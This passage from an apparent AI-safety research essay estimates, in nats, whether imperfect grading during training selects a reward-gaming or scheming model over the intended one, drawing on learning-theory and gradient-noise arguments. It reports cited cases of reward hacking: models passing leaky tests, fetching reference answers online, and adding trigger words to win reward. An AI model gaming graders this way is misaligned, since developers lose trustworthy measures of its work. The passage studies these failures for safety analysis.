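So the parallel argument refutes only those counting arguments for scheming that count the wrong things. The reply still doesn't give a number, because nobody knows how many parameter settings implement each motive. One critic in the same discussion asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. A defender answered that, under any reasonable weighting, the unintended ways to generalise vastly outweigh the intended one. The critic objected that this would seem to rule out much of what deep learning already does well, and cited a game-playing agent that had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct it.

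Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate place for a goal, which training could fill with any one of many possible goals. They expect a collection of habits, each triggered by certain contexts, which people may or may not describe as a goal. If they are right, the number of possible goals does not correspond to anything in the network. On simplicity, they argue that known biases of neural networks probably count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that it could succeed.

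Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. A probability of 0.1% corresponds to log odds of only 6.9 nats against. They meant it as an overall estimate, not a prior, but the conversion shows how weak a confident-sounding prior can be. If 0.1% were the prior weight of training-gaming in the running example, the 100-nat loss gap would easily outweigh it.

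### Volume of parameter space

The third measure is the probability that randomly set parameters land in a given region of parameter space. Mingard and colleagues used the same kind of prior for small networks. It requires neither a programming language nor a list of goals. If random parameters are e^69.3 times as likely to land in the intended model's region as in the training-gaming model's, the prior gap is 69.3 nats.

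*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Scherlis and Belrose, attempts this measurement for single networks. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability of drawing a network that behaves almost identically at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 830 million nats. To detect a prior gap of 69.3 nats between two such networks, we would have to measure each log-probability to better than one part in 12 million. The simplest form of their estimator usually underestimates the probability by millions of orders of magnitude. Their correction improves the estimate, but it is still far from precise enough to detect such a gap.

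The method can detect large differences in volume. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that had memorised their training data and did badly on new data occupied smaller volumes than networks that generalised. This agrees with the reply to the parallel argument, which is that bad solutions exist and a researcher can find them on purpose, but each takes up little space. Determining whether schemers take up less space than intended models would require a much finer measurement. Random parameters are also the wrong starting distribution for a model that has already learned from human text.

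### Working with either sign

There is no agreed measure of the prior gap, so the prior may favour either training-gaming or the intended model. The table uses the running example, in which β = 1 and training-gaming has a loss advantage of 100 nats. It gives the log odds of training-gaming over the intended model, so a negative number means the intended model is more likely.

| Prior gap | In nats | If the prior favours the intended model | If the prior favours training-gaming |
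|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 | 93.1 | 106.9 |
| 50 bits | 34.7 | 65.3 | 134.7 |
| 100 bits | 69.3 | 30.7 | 169.3 |
| 1,000 bits | 693 | −593 | 793 |
| 10,000 bits | 6,931 | −6,831 | 7,031 |

If the prior gap is 100 bits or less, training-gaming has the higher posterior probability whichever sign the gap has, and the sign changes only the margin. At 1,000 bits (693 nats), the sign determines the result, because a loss advantage of 100 nats is too small to offset the gap.

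If the prior favours training-gaming, the intended model can lose even when the reward contains no mistakes. With perfect grading and equal losses, a 100-bit prior gap leaves training-gaming 69.3 nats ahead, so the intended model can win only by having a lower loss. If, as before, working out what the grader will reward adds 0.0001 nats to the training-gaming model's loss per correctly graded example, the intended model wins by 30.7 nats. With the 1,000 grading mistakes restored, this added loss and the gain from gaming nearly cancel, so the model favoured by the prior wins.

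Setting the prior gap to zero because its sign is uncertain can give the wrong answer. Suppose the gap is 1,000 bits (about 693 nats) and equally likely to favour either side. With a loss advantage of 100 nats, training-gaming loses by 593 nats in one case and wins by 793 in the other, so its probability is about one half. Averaging the two priors in log odds would give a gap of zero, and the loss advantage would then make training-gaming look nearly certain.

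### A complexity cost that grows with the data

The prior gaps so far have been fixed numbers, but the complexity term in the comparison by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grew with the number of examples. The theory behind that comparison gives a different way to measure simplicity in nats.

The free energy of a region of parameter space around one solution is minus the natural logarithm of the sum of prior × exp(−total loss) over all the settings in the region. Lower free energy means more posterior weight, and the difference in free energy between two regions is their log odds. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that free energy equals the average total loss under the posterior plus the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. Free energy is therefore the minimum of F, the quantity the Gibbs posterior minimises, when β = 1.

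The mathematician Sumio Watanabe proved that, under technical conditions and for large n,

free energy ≈ n × (mean loss of the solution) + λ × ln n.

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a measure of neural network complexity. It is the same exponent as before, but for the parameter settings near one solution. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings with expected loss within ε of the solution's own loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If λ is 2, making ε ten times smaller makes the volume a hundred times smaller.

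Simple cases show what the coefficient λ measures. If a model has one parameter w and loss w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this region is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With d parameters that each affect the loss in this way, λ = d/2. The loss w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so λ is only 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. So λ is half a count of parameters in which loosely determined ones count for less, and a difference of 5 in λ corresponds to ten extra parameters that have to be set precisely.

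The w² case also shows that the prior penalty grows with ln n. Being off by 1/1,000 raises the total loss over a million examples by 1 nat. With a hundred million examples, an error of only 1/10,000 raises it by the same amount. The usable range is then ten times narrower, which adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the penalty.

Now suppose the training-gaming model has the higher coefficient, perhaps because it has to represent the grader's habits in detail. At a million examples, a coefficient difference of 5 gives it a complexity penalty of 69.1 nats, but its loss advantage of 100 nats still exceeds that by 30.9. With ten times as much data of the same quality, the penalty rises to 80.6 nats and the loss advantage to 1,000. The next table extends the calculation, with all amounts in nats.

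| Examples (n) | Loss advantage of training-gaming | Cost of a coefficient difference of 5 | Cost of a coefficient difference of 50 | Fixed 1,000-bit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 57.6 | 576 | 693 |
| 1 million | 100 | 69.1 | 691 | 693 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 80.6 | 806 | 693 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 92.1 | 921 | 693 |

At a million examples, a fixed 1,000-bit gap and a coefficient difference of 50 have nearly the same effect, and the loss advantage overcomes neither. It overcomes the fixed gap at 6.9 million examples and the coefficient difference at about 7.9 million. A penalty that grows with ln n takes only slightly more data to overcome than a fixed one.

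Changing β changes the effective number of examples in both terms. At β = 0.5, a million examples count as 500,000. The loss advantage falls to 50 nats, but the penalty for a coefficient difference of 5 is still 65.6 nats, so the intended model's log posterior probability is 15.6 nats higher.

The formula leaves out smaller terms, and *Programs as Singularities* warns that some of them may be significant when the solutions are programs. One such term is any fixed preference in the prior. It becomes negligible as n goes to infinity, but a fixed lead of 100 bits outweighs a coefficient difference of 5 up to a million examples. A fuller estimate of the prior gap would therefore add a fixed part to the coefficient difference times ln n. It should not also add a description-length gap if that would count the same complexity twice.

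Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones from a Gibbs posterior, measuring how much higher the mean loss is on average than at the trained settings, and multiplying the increase by βn. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such estimates can reveal differences in complexity between networks with similar training losses. No published estimate compares an intended model with a schemer, so it is unknown which has the higher λ.

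### Networks that switch solutions

If training follows this trade-off, a network should first adopt a simple solution with a higher loss and later switch to a complex one with a lower loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence came from a hidden linear rule, drawn from a fixed set of M rules, and the network had to predict every output from the input-output pairs before it. A network could use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule, or memorise the M rules and work out which one applied. Memorising gives a lower training loss but does worse on new rules.

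With very few rules, the networks went straight to memorising. With between 16 and 128 rules, they first moved towards ridge regression and later turned away from it, so their loss on new rules fell and then rose. The estimated learning coefficient of the memorising solution increased with the number of rules, and overtook that of ridge regression at about the number where this detour first appeared. If the intended model is simpler than the training-gaming one, the same pattern would produce intended behaviour early in training and gaming later.

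The theory failed when there were 362 rules or more. The networks reached ridge regression and stayed there. Memorising still had a slightly lower loss, so the formula predicts that they would eventually switch to it. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the networks were too small, training was too short, or gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference here. This matters for scheming because the claim that enough imperfect training overcomes any fixed prior depends on the same long-run prediction.

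A similar sequence appears in reinforcement learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left regardless of where the cheese was. It then learned to head for the top-left region while passing through the cheese where it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, the shortfall in reward dropped sharply and the estimated learning coefficient jumped.

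Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, went further and fitted a log-odds rule to such transitions. They studied three kinds of task, including linear regression, in which a transformer could again either memorise or generalise. To measure complexity, they compressed the code and data that each solution needs and took the smallest file size K. Their rule for memorising over generalising is

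log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (mean loss gap) − 0.693 × (K_memorise^b − K_generalise^b),

where N is the amount of training and α, b and γ are numbers that they fitted to the networks' predictions. With only these three numbers for each kind of task, the rule matched the networks closely across different amounts of training and numbers of tasks, including combinations left out of the fit. In linear regression it accounted for 97% of the variation in their predictions on average.

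Two features of the fit complicate the simple conversion into nats. First, the loss term grows more slowly than the amount of training, so ten times as much training gives the loss gap less than ten times the influence. Second, the prior depends on K raised to the power b. If b were 0.5, solutions of 10,000 and 40,000 bits would differ by only 100 bits in the prior (200 minus 100) instead of 30,000. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that b was smaller in wider networks. If that holds for much larger models, the same difference in description length would add fewer nats to the prior gap, and a smaller loss gap would outweigh it.

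## Measuring the loss gap that an imperfect reward creates

Unlike the prior gap, the loss gap depends on training data and scores that a company can inspect. In the example of a million graded answers, we assumed that the grader marked 1,000 wrong answers as correct and that gaming gained 0.1 nats on each. To replace these assumptions with measurements, the company would have to find the examples on which intended and gaming behaviour score differently. It would then estimate their share of the data and the average gain from gaming on each, multiply the two, and subtract what gaming costs on all the other examples:

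mean loss gap = p × g − (1 − p) × c.

Here p is the share, g is the average gain and c is the average increase in loss on the remaining examples. In the running example, p = 0.001, g = 0.1 nats and c = 0, for a total of 100 nats.

### From grader errors to a loss gap

To estimate p, reviewers can take a random sample of the training data, work out the right answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and then compare the two. The sample has to be large because errors are rare. In the running example, 10,000 random examples would contain about 10 misgraded ones, but the count could easily be 4 or 16 by chance. Scaled up to the full data set, those counts imply gains of 40 and 160 nats, which fall on either side of the prior gap of 69.3 nats. With a sample of 100,000, the estimate would usually fall between 80 and 120 nats.

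Estimating g and c requires the losses of both models on the same examples, but neither model exists yet. Researchers could use stand-ins, such as two copies of one model, one instructed to do what the user wants and the other to get the highest score. A copy told to game the reward is probably clumsier at it than a model that learned to do so in training, so this method may underestimate g and overestimate c.

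The company also can't use the grader's error rate as p, because some errors give gaming no advantage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, separates random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the response. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones at random. Right answers then receive an average reward of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.05. No model can predict which answers the grader will misjudge, so gaming gains nothing. Right answers still receive 0.8 more than wrong ones on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect grader.

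The effect of a systematic error also depends on whether the test is too lenient or too strict. If a test is too lenient, gaming helps only where the intended model would have failed. If the intended model solves 95% of the tasks with lenient tests, a gaming model can gain at most 0.05 more reward per task on average. A test that is too strict can reduce the intended model's reward to zero, as the leap-year test did, but the gaming model benefits only if it can access or predict what the test requires.

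### Error rates in benchmarks

Many of the published figures come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing finished models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark built from real software bugs. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task never specified, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description left out. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

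The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which the auditors chose because a strong model found them hard. The 82 flawed problems they found are 16.4% of the full set. Models can't see these tests, so a model trying to game them would usually fail them too, unless it knew something that the task description left out. Models sometimes have such knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model used its knowledge of the software's later release notes to guess which parameter the hidden tests would require.

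OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an agent-assisted review classified 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, while a panel of engineers classified 34.1% as broken. The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%.

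Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for lenient tests by having a model try to write patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 22.4% of the time. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs when shown part of the correct fix, and 32.0% when not shown it. So p depends on the model as well as on the tests, and an audit with a weak model will underestimate what a stronger one could exploit.

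A finished model's cheating rate is yet another quantity. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, a judge model reviewed 500 passing runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and flagged 24 (4.8%) as reward hacking. A low rate could mean that the tests offer few chances to cheat or that the model rarely takes them.

### Error rates in training sets

To estimate the loss gap, we need error rates in training data, and fewer of these are available. Rajan examined three public training sets of coding work in which every patch had passed its tests. In the largest sample, from the data used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B, Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong. That figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how one combines the verdicts of two reviewing models. The rates in the other two sets were 5.4% and 2.3%.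 No person labelled these patches. Some of the patches judged wrong were blatant, such as one that made an exception for the exact path the test checked, but others were partial fixes that read like honest attempts.

This difference matters for the loss gap, because an intended model of limited ability also gets undeserved reward for its honest mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short programming tasks with about three tests per task, and compared them with models trained on the same tasks with about a hundred tests per task. In the main experiment, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests, about 48% were actually wrong. But the models had produced the same wrong outputs before training, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps. Zhang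 interprets this as training selecting existing errors, and does not claim that the same would hold for larger models or longer runs.

Larger training runs contain errors that reward behavior closer to gaming. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across 147 environments, each with its own tasks and grader. Repeated audits during the run found that 60 environments had exposed some form of the reference answer to the model. In one audit of another coding environment, after the developers had closed an earlier leak, the model obtained the solution from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

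That makes g roughly 0.53 in that environment, although the sessions that found a solution may have had different tasks from those that did not. If it were the only flawed environment, and training sampled all 147 equally, the mean gap would be 0.53 / 147, or about 0.0036 of reward per session. This figure is in units of reward, so we can't compare it with a prior gap in nats until we know the temperature for that reward. The leak was also open for only part of the run. Each grader repair during training changes p, so developers who keep making repairs need to add up the gain period by period.

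For mathematics, developers often grade responses with a program that compares the final answer with a reference, or with a second model that acts as a judge. On one benchmark of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Reward models can also err towards rejection, and one accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In another study, researchers trained a model against a network that graded its reasoning steps, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the responses. The 43% figure is closer to what we need because it measures how much of the reward gain came from wording.

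Graders can also get worse as the model they grade improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. An error rate measured before training may therefore be far below the rate at the end.

The running example's error rate of 0.1% is low compared with these figures. If we used the lowest of Rajan's three training-set rates, 2.3%, and kept the gain at 0.1 nats per error, a million examples would give gaming an advantage of 2,300 nats, enough to outweigh a 1,000-bit prior gap. If only one in twenty of those errors rewarded gaming over honest work, the advantage would be 115 nats. Published audits don't show which total is closer to the truth, because auditors have counted wrong verdicts but haven't measured how differently gaming and honest models would score on them.

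### Small costs on ordinary examples

An audit of only the misgraded examples measures p and g but not c. As we saw earlier, a cost of only 0.0001 nats on each correctly graded example cancels almost all of the 100-nat advantage. A cost that small would lower the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 89.991%. Any cost above about 0.000031 nats per example reduces the advantage of gaming below the 69.3 nats needed to overcome the prior.

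The extra loss need not be spread evenly across examples. If a gaming model looked for a trick where there was none and lost 1 nat each time, 100 such mistakes in a million examples would cancel its whole advantage.

The harm to accuracy may shrink during training, however. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any response containing a chosen word, whether or not the sum was right. When the word was "python", the models learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and their true accuracy fell to almost zero. The researchers then replaced the faulty grader with a correct one on some of the training steps. Using the correct grader on every second step prevented the collapse, but using it on every tenth did not. In most of these mixed runs, the models kept the rewarded habit and learned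 to combine it with correct reasoning.

The steps with a correct grader serve as ordinary examples. They penalised the careless version of the habit and left a version that added little loss, so we should not assume that the value of c for a clumsy stand-in also applies to a model at the end of a long run.

### Differences that average to zero

Two models also differ in many ways that have nothing to do with gaming. One may be slightly better at geometry problems and the other at string handling. Suppose these differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per example. If they are independent across examples, their sum has a standard deviation of

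0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100 nats.

This noise is as large as the advantage from gaming. At β = 1, the training-gaming model needs a total advantage of 69.3 nats to catch up with the intended model. If its total varies around 100 nats with a standard deviation of 100, it falls short about 38% of the time. Clustered differences make the noise larger. If each block of 100 similar examples shifted together, the standard deviation would be 1,000 nats.

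More data of the same quality makes the advantage easier to distinguish from noise, because the advantage grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the noise grows only with the square root of n. Gaming the reward gains 1 nat against noise of 10 nats with 10,000 examples, and 10,000 nats against noise of 1,000 with a hundred million.

The noise also explains why the procedure starts by finding the misgraded examples. If researchers compared the two models on 10,000 random examples, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.001 nats, ten times the gap. Reducing it to a tenth of the gap would take a hundred million examples, a hundred times the size of the training set. Summed over the 1,000 misgraded examples alone, the gain is 100 nats and the noise is only about 3.

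There is no such shortcut for measuring the extra loss from gaming on ordinary examples. That loss is spread over 999,000 examples, on which irrelevant differences between any two models add about 100 nats of noise, so researchers would have to compare many pairs of stand-ins that differed in their irrelevant habits. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error would fall to about 10 nats. That is just about small enough to tell whether the extra loss exceeds 30.7 nats, the point beyond which gaming is no longer favored.

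### One exception in place of a new goal

Even a perfectly measured loss gap between the intended model and the training-gaming model leaves out other candidates. Suppose the 1,000 misgraded examples in the running example are all date problems, misgraded because the grader's calendar routine treats 1900 as a leap year. A model that treated 1900 as a leap year in date problems but otherwise did what its developers wanted would gain the same 100 nats as the training-gaming model.

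Suppose this exception adds 30 bits to the description of the intended model, which lowers its log prior weight by 20.8 nats. The intended model with the exception is then 79.2 nats ahead of the plain intended model. Training-gaming is only 30.7 nats ahead of the plain intended model, so it trails the version with the exception by 48.5 nats, or about 10²¹ to 1. The plain intended model still has less posterior weight than training-gaming, as in the two-way comparison, but the model with the most weight is nearly identical to the plain intended model.

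The result depends on how many separate causes the errors have. The next table divides the 1,000 errors equally among several causes and applies a 30-bit penalty for each exception. It gives all log odds and penalties in nats, with β = 1.

| Separate causes | Errors per cause | Prior cost of all the exceptions | Intended model with exceptions over plain intended model | Training-gaming over the more probable of those two |
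|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.8 | 79.2 | −48.5 |
| 3 | 333 | 62.4 | 37.6 | −6.9 |
| 4 | 250 | 83.2 | 16.8 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 207.9 | −107.9 | 30.7 |

Each exception carries the same prior penalty however few errors it covers, while a general policy of predicting the grader covers all of them with one penalty. If the errors have three causes, the exceptions together still have a slightly smaller penalty than gaming, but with four causes their penalty is larger. With ten, each exception would gain 10 nats and incur a penalty of 20.8, so none is worth adding, and only gaming benefits from the errors. A hundred mistakes with varied causes can therefore be stronger evidence for gaming than a thousand copies of the same mistake.

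Real errors often share causes. The 24 runs that the judge flagged in *K2-Horizon* came from only 10 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it should have handled. Formatting answers tidily would avoid nearly all of those failures, and few people would call that gaming.

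Egashira and colleagues observed models learning habits of this kind. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models began their responses with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. Another added repetitive English words to its response, which happened to make the language detector misclassify it. A model can learn such habits without having high reward as its goal, or even representing the grader.

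The same experiments show that a large potential gain does not always establish a habit. The researchers tested many three-token trigger phrases, each of which guaranteed a reward. Phrases that were rare at the start and usually appeared with wrong answers became even rarer. Training can only reward behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so a loss gap calculated from the best possible exploit may overstate how strongly training pushes the model toward it. The Gibbs posterior captures part of this if we give a rare behaviour a low prior weight.

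Habits can also be broader than a single exception. The environments in *Avalon-M1* that leaked reference answers most often did so in feedback text, tool results or error messages. The habit of looking for the answer in whatever the environment returns would work in many of them, and it is simple relative to the number of errors it covers. A model with this habit would still have no reason to seek reward where the environment returned nothing useful.

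### Changed beliefs about what developers want

Training can also close the gap by changing the model's beliefs without changing its goal. Suppose a model wants to do what its developers intend but keeps losing reward because it ignores tests that look wrong. Training might weaken its wish to help, but it could just as well teach the model that these developers want code that passes the supplied tests, even if the tests are wrong. Some customers do want that, for example because older software depends on the mistake, so a model that has read a lot about programming may find the belief natural.

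This mistaken belief covers errors with many unrelated causes, which the narrow exceptions could not do. If adding it lowers the prior weight of the intended model by 40 bits, or 27.7 nats, the model still gains the full 100 nats and finishes 41.6 nats ahead of training-gaming, however many causes the misgraded examples have.

A loss gap against the intended model therefore raises the log-odds of the reward-seeker, the schemer, the model with an exception and the model with a changed belief by the same 100 nats relative to the intended model, and leaves the odds among those four where the prior put them. The four could still behave very differently in use. If a user explains that a test is wrong and asks for correct code, the model with the changed belief has a reason to comply, while a reward-seeker may still write whatever it expects to score well.

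Separating these two models in training would require examples where the developers' wishes are unmistakable but the grader rewards something else. For example, a task could include the leap-year rule and a warning that the test for 1900 is wrong, but still use that test to score the answer. The model with the changed belief would write the correct function and lose reward. If the training-gaming model gained 0.1 nats on each such example, and the two models scored equally on everything else, it would need 416 of these examples to make up the 41.6 nats.

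## Estimating the effective temperature of training

The figure of 416 examples holds only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the training-gaming model would need about 4,160 examples. When reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty, developers set the temperature through the size of the penalty, but most training has no such setting. If that training has a temperature, it has to come from the procedure itself, and the usual candidate is the randomness in the training steps.

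### Temperature from gradient noise

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch of B examples and computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the batch's mean loss fastest. It then subtracts the gradient times a step size ε from the parameters. Because the batch is only a sample, its gradient differs randomly from the gradient for all the data. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² in some direction, their average over a batch has variance σ²/B.

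A model with one parameter w shows how this noise produces a temperature. Suppose its mean loss is aw²/2, where a is the curvature. Each step multiplies w by 1 − εa and adds a random error with variance ε²σ²/B. After many steps the variance v of w stops changing, so

v = (1 − εa)² × v + ε²σ²/B.

When εa is small, the solution is v ≈ εσ²/(2aB). If the noise is Gaussian, the long-run density of w is proportional to exp(−w²/(2v)), and substituting for v gives

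long-run density ∝ exp(−2B × mean loss / (εσ²)).

This is a Gibbs distribution whose temperature rises with step size and falls with batch size, because larger batches average out more noise. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) therefore calls the ratio ε/B the "effective temperature".

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the general result for many parameters. They work with mean loss and write S for the batch size. They assume small steps, a loss that is quadratic near its minimum, and Gaussian noise that stays the same throughout that region. Their result allows more noise in some directions than in others, and the formula above is the special case with variance σ² in every direction. In a linear regression on wine quality data, the spread of the parameters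 closely matched their prediction.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) uses different conventions. Its cost is the loss summed over all N examples, plus any penalty on large parameters, and its "noise scale" is approximately εN/B. With equal noise in every direction, the long-run density is exp(−cost/T), where T is proportional to the noise scale. Filling in the constant gives T = εNσ²/(2B). Without a penalty, the cost is N times the mean loss, so N cancels and the two results agree.

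### Batch size in place of the number of examples

The multiplier on mean loss is βn in the Gibbs posterior and 2B/(εσ²) in the long-run density. The long-run multiplier depends on the batch size, the step size and the noise, but not on the number of examples. The next table applies it to the running example, where the mean loss gap is 0.0001 and the prior gap is 69.3 nats in favour of the intended model. The table assumes σ² = 1, which is illustrative, like the other numbers.

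| Batch size | Step size | Multiplier (βn) | Loss gap in nats | Log odds of training-gaming over intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 512,000 | 51.2 | −18.1 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 1,024,000 | 102.4 | 33.1 |
| 512 | 0.002 | 512,000 | 51.2 | −18.1 |
| 2,560 | 0.001 | 5,120,000 | 512 | 442.7 |

At a batch size of 256, the odds favor the intended model by about 73 million to 1, while at 512 they favor training-gaming by about 230 trillion to 1. The two are equally likely at a batch size of 347. An engineer might choose between 256 and 512 based on chip memory, without considering the model's motives. However, engineers who double the batch size often double the step size too, which leaves the temperature and the odds unchanged. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) suggests that well-tuned runs should have the same temperature at every batch size.

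Momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries part of each step over into the next, also affects the temperature. By Smith and Le's formula, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 raises it tenfold, so the loss gap at a batch size of 256 contributes only 5.1 nats.

The missing n matters for the earlier claim that more data of the same quality favours the training-gaming model, because that claim assumed a fixed β. If the company trains on ten million equally badly graded examples but keeps its batch and step sizes, β falls to a tenth and the loss gap still counts for 51.2 nats. The claim holds again if the company enlarges its batches along with its data. Smith and Le trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and found that the batch size with the best test accuracy grew in proportion to the step size and, above about 20,000 examples, to the size of the training set. A company that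 followed this rule would use batches of 2,560 for ten million examples, and the loss gap would count for 512 nats.

### Noise that differs between directions and solutions

Real gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, proved, under some assumptions about long-run behaviour, that SGD settles into a Gibbs distribution for the loss only if the noise is equal in every direction. Otherwise the distribution follows a different function of the parameters, whose minima can be elsewhere. In small image classifiers, they found noise in only 0.3% to 2% of directions, and signs that the parameters drift in slow loops instead of jittering at random. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also restricts the rule that temperature is proportional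 to ε/B to special cases, such as noise that is nearly equal in every direction.

In the simplest case of unequal noise, each parameter has its own noise and its own quadratic loss, so each has its own temperature. With batches of 256, a loss difference of 0.0001 shifts the log posterior odds by 51.2 nats in a direction where σ² is 1 and by 5,120 nats where σ² is 0.01, so no single β describes both directions.

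A rough check shows that σ² cannot be 1 in every direction for a large model. Mandt and colleagues showed that SGD keeps the mean loss above its minimum by an average of ε/(4B) times the sum of σ² over all parameters. With batches of 256 and steps of 0.001, this excess is about 0.001 nats for a thousand parameters but 977 nats for a billion, far worse than random guessing. If the noise is still equal in every direction, σ² would have to be about 0.0001 to keep the excess at 0.1 nats with a billion parameters. The loss gap in the running example would then count for 500,000 nats and outweigh every prior gap considered so far.

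Noise can also differ between the two solutions. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) estimated temperatures from training runs without assuming the formula. They trained image classifiers at many fixed step sizes, for 1.6 million steps each, and measured the average loss and the entropy, a measure of how widely the parameters spread. If training balances loss against entropy, the temperature is the increase in loss per unit increase in entropy as the step size grows. In a network too small to fit all its training data, this temperature rose smoothly with the step size. In a larger network that could fit all the data, it fell towards zero at small step sizes, because each example's gradient, and therefore the noise, vanishes at a perfect fit.

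This could favour training-gaming in a way that a single σ² doesn't capture. Suppose a training-gaming model can predict every verdict of a flawed grader, while the intended model disagrees with some of them. The noise would then fade near the training-gaming model but persist near the intended one, so training could drift away from the intended model but rarely leave the training-gaming one. If some of the grader's errors are unpredictable, neither model can fit them all, and the noise persists near both.

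### Runs that stop before they settle

The long-run density describes a process that has run long enough for its starting point to no longer matter. In a direction with curvature a, this takes on the order of 1/(εa) steps. One pass through a million examples in batches of 256 takes about 3,900 steps, so with ε = 0.001 only directions with a curvature above about 0.26 would settle in that time. In the underparameterised experiments of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, the runs with the smallest step sizes had not settled even after 1.6 million steps.

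Training can take far longer to move between two separate solutions than to settle around one. Mandt and colleagues analysed the surroundings of a single minimum, and note that the time to escape from one typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. If the exponent is the barrier height times βn, as in simple physical models, a barrier of 0.0001 nats per example multiplies the waiting time by e^51.2, or about 10²². So if βn is large enough for a tiny loss gap to be decisive, even a tiny barrier is almost impassable. The formula can therefore compare the intended model with the training-gaming one only if training can move between them with almost no rise in mean loss. Networks with many parameters may have such routes, but the formula is no evidence that one exists here.

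Developers also usually reduce the step size during a run. For example, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) trained a standard image classifier as a baseline and reduced the step size by a factor of 2,000 over the run. By the formula, βn rises by the same factor. The final value is probably the wrong one to use, because steps that small can no longer move a network from one solution to another. It would be better to use the value from when the run last had a real chance of switching solutions, but we don't know when that is.

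### Adam and AdamW

Most developers of large language models use Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain SGD. Both divide each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, calculated where these methods settle near a quadratic minimum. The variance of the parameters is proportional to σ²/B under SGD and to the square root of that, σ/√B, under Adam. With equal noise in every direction, the multiplier on mean loss under Adam is 2√B/(εσ).

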